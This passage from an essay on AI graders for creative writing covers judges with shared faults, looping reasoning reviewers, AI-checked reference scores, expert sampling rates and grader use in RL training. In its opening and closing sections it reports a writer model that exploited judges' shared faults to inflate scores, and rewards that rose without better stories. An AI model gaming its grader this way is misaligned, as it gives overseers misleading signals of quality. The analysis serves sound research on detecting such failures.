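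The scores probably rose because the writer model learned to exploit faults that the judges share. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also acquire its particular faults, so text that exploits the copy can exploit the original too. GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, evidently shared enough of these faults to overrate the text as well. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same one, so although a judge from another company might have detected the problem, I wouldn't rely on it.

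The experiment used no human readers, and its judges are older than today's best. A current model might well reject these particular outputs. The result is still a reason for caution about stronger graders in general, because a fairly weak writer model fooled two much stronger judges without being instructed to.

### When reasoning gets in the way

Reasoning lowered the accuracy of the graders that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), at the University of Birmingham, found a more basic problem in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*. They trained three small models to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words, giving a comment and a score for each of 14 criteria, such as pacing and originality. They trained one version of each model to write the review directly and another to write out its reasoning first.

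The versions without reasoning finished nearly every review. Those with reasoning finished only 86% to 91%, mostly because they got stuck repeating the same kind of remark hundreds of times. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did finish, its reasoning slightly improved its agreement with the reference scores. Its weighted kappa was 0.04 higher than when the same model skipped the reasoning.

Reviews left unfinished because the reviewer got stuck in a loop could distort a training run. About 96% of the loops occurred in three criteria, and different models often got stuck on the same criterion for the same story. If a developer scored every unfinished review as zero, the writer model might learn to avoid stories that trigger loops, whatever their quality. Making the reviewer's word choice more random reduced the loop rate from 14.5% to 4.5% in a test on 200 stories, so the problem may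 be fixable and not a lasting reason to avoid reviewers that reason.

### Graders checked by other graders

The reference scores in the Birmingham study came from language models. Three models scored the stories, many of which another model had written. The researchers dropped one scorer because 93% of its scores were 10s, and used a further model to combine the reviews from the other two. Yet another model checked a sample of the combined comments and judged only 72.9% of them faithful to the story. The two remaining reviewers also hardly agreed with each other (intraclass correlation 0.21). Liu, Bahja and Lee state that none of their measures shows agreement with human judgement. The small gain from reasoning depends on these reference scores, though the finding about unfinished reviews doesn't.

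Researchers often check one AI judge against others. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on creative generation, had five models rescore the same 950 responses to test the reliability of its main judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Agreement was moderate for quality and novelty, and weaker for diversity. This helps check whether the results depend on one model's quirks, but it can't reveal a preference that all five share, and four of the five came from OpenAI.

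*LitReview Arena* (2026), which evaluates machine-written literature reviews, shows that AI judges can share preferences that experts don't. Two judges from different companies agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality it measured, including ones on which they matched experts poorly. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so the judges had a fairly consistent standard to match. The paper suggests that both judges may have favoured surface polish over well-supported claims.

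Suppose grader A agrees with grader B on 90 of 100 pairs of stories. If B agrees with experts on 60 of the pairs, A agrees with them on between 50 and 70. If B agrees with experts on 85, A agrees with them on between 75 and 95. The 90% figure measures only how often A and B agree, so someone has to compare one of them with experts to learn how well either judges quality.

Asking the grader to explain its scores doesn't solve the problem, because the explanations can be inaccurate. *What is Good?* (2026) examined the reasoning that two models wrote while rating literary texts, and found that their stated reasons didn't always match how they scored the texts.

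### What a small expert sample can catch

A developer could have experts grade a small sample at regular intervals and let the AI grader do the rest. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which uses a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share.

Suppose an expert reads 30 new 1,500-word stories at each check, which takes about three hours. The table shows how likely a fault is to turn up in the sample.

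| Share of all stories with the fault | Chance of seeing it at least once | Chance of seeing it at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% | 82% |
| 5% | 79% | 45% |
| 2% | 45% | 12% |

The check would have caught the Llama model that stopped attempting its tasks, since an expert would have needed to read only one output. It would also catch incoherent endings if they appeared in a tenth of the stories. It would often miss a fault that appeared in one story out of 50, and a company whose model writes millions of stories would publish that fault many thousands of times.

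Repetition is harder to catch because a reader has to see a phrase at least twice before it looks like a habit. If a phrase appears in 10% of stories, one person who reads all 30 has an 82% chance of seeing it at least twice. If six people read five stories each, the chance that any of them sees it at least twice is only 40%. To catch repetition, the developer should give the whole sample to one reader, even though several readers would better show how tastes differ.

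Small samples often miss a gradual decline. By the earlier sample-size formula, 30 comparisons between two saved copies of a model can reliably detect a preference of about 75%, but not one of 60%. The developer can combine several checks to detect a smaller difference, but training may have gone much further by then.

Experts can also test the grader on the latest stories. With 100 comparisons, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a fall to 70% could be chance, but a fall to 55% would be obvious. Some of the stories should be ones the grader scored highest, because those are likely to exploit its faults more often. The rest should be chosen at random, because the top-scoring stories alone would make the model's ordinary work look worse than it is.

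None of this helps if the experts have no common standard. If they agree as little as the seven students did, they would need to make far more comparisons before their average meant much. A check will also miss any fault that all its experts overlook, so the developer should replace some of them from time to time.

### How good a grader needs to be

Whether a stronger grader solves the problem depends on what the developer does with its scores. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a good verifier: it should track the truth, require much less work than producing an answer, and remain accurate when a model is trained to get its approval. A grader that meets only the first two can still be useful if the developer doesn't train any model on its scores.

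Screening out bad drafts is the least demanding use of a grader. Suppose a grader picks the better of two random drafts two times out of three, which means a correlation of 0.5 with quality under the earlier assumptions. An editor who discards the lowest-scoring quarter of drafts then removes about 59% of the worst tenth and only about 4% of the best tenth. The grader's mistakes do limited harm, and the writer model isn't trained on them. The editor should still read a few rejected drafts, in case the grader keeps discarding one kind of good writing, such as plain prose.

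Ranking models needs more care, because a grader that favours one model's style can reverse the order. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* advises checking each judge against true answers separately for each model it evaluates. For prose, the developer could use expert comparisons to correct the grader's results. Suppose the grader prefers a new model's story in 70% of 2,000 pairs. Experts judge 200 of those pairs and prefer the new model in 52%, while the grader prefers it in 71% of the same 200. The grader overstates the preference by 19 points, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 51%. This estimate isn't much more precise than the 200 expert comparisons alone, but it keeps the developer from placing too much confidence in the grader's other 1,800 judgments.

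Long training is the most demanding use of a grader, because the grader must stay accurate while the writer model learns to exploit its faults. A stronger grader may have faults that are harder to exploit, but how the developer uses it may matter as much. *Rubric Curriculum RL* kept improving a model's stories for more than 1,000 steps with a grader of only 4 billion parameters. The grader compared stories in pairs, and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. They chose that interval because models trained on a single criterion kept improving on it, while the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

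When the researchers used a fixed rubric and separate scores instead, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve. Pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric worked much better. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the resulting model won 69.6% of comparisons with the original model on one benchmark, against 73.9% for the full method. The professional annotators compared only the full method with the original model, so their judgments confirm that the stories improved but do not show which part of the method was responsible.
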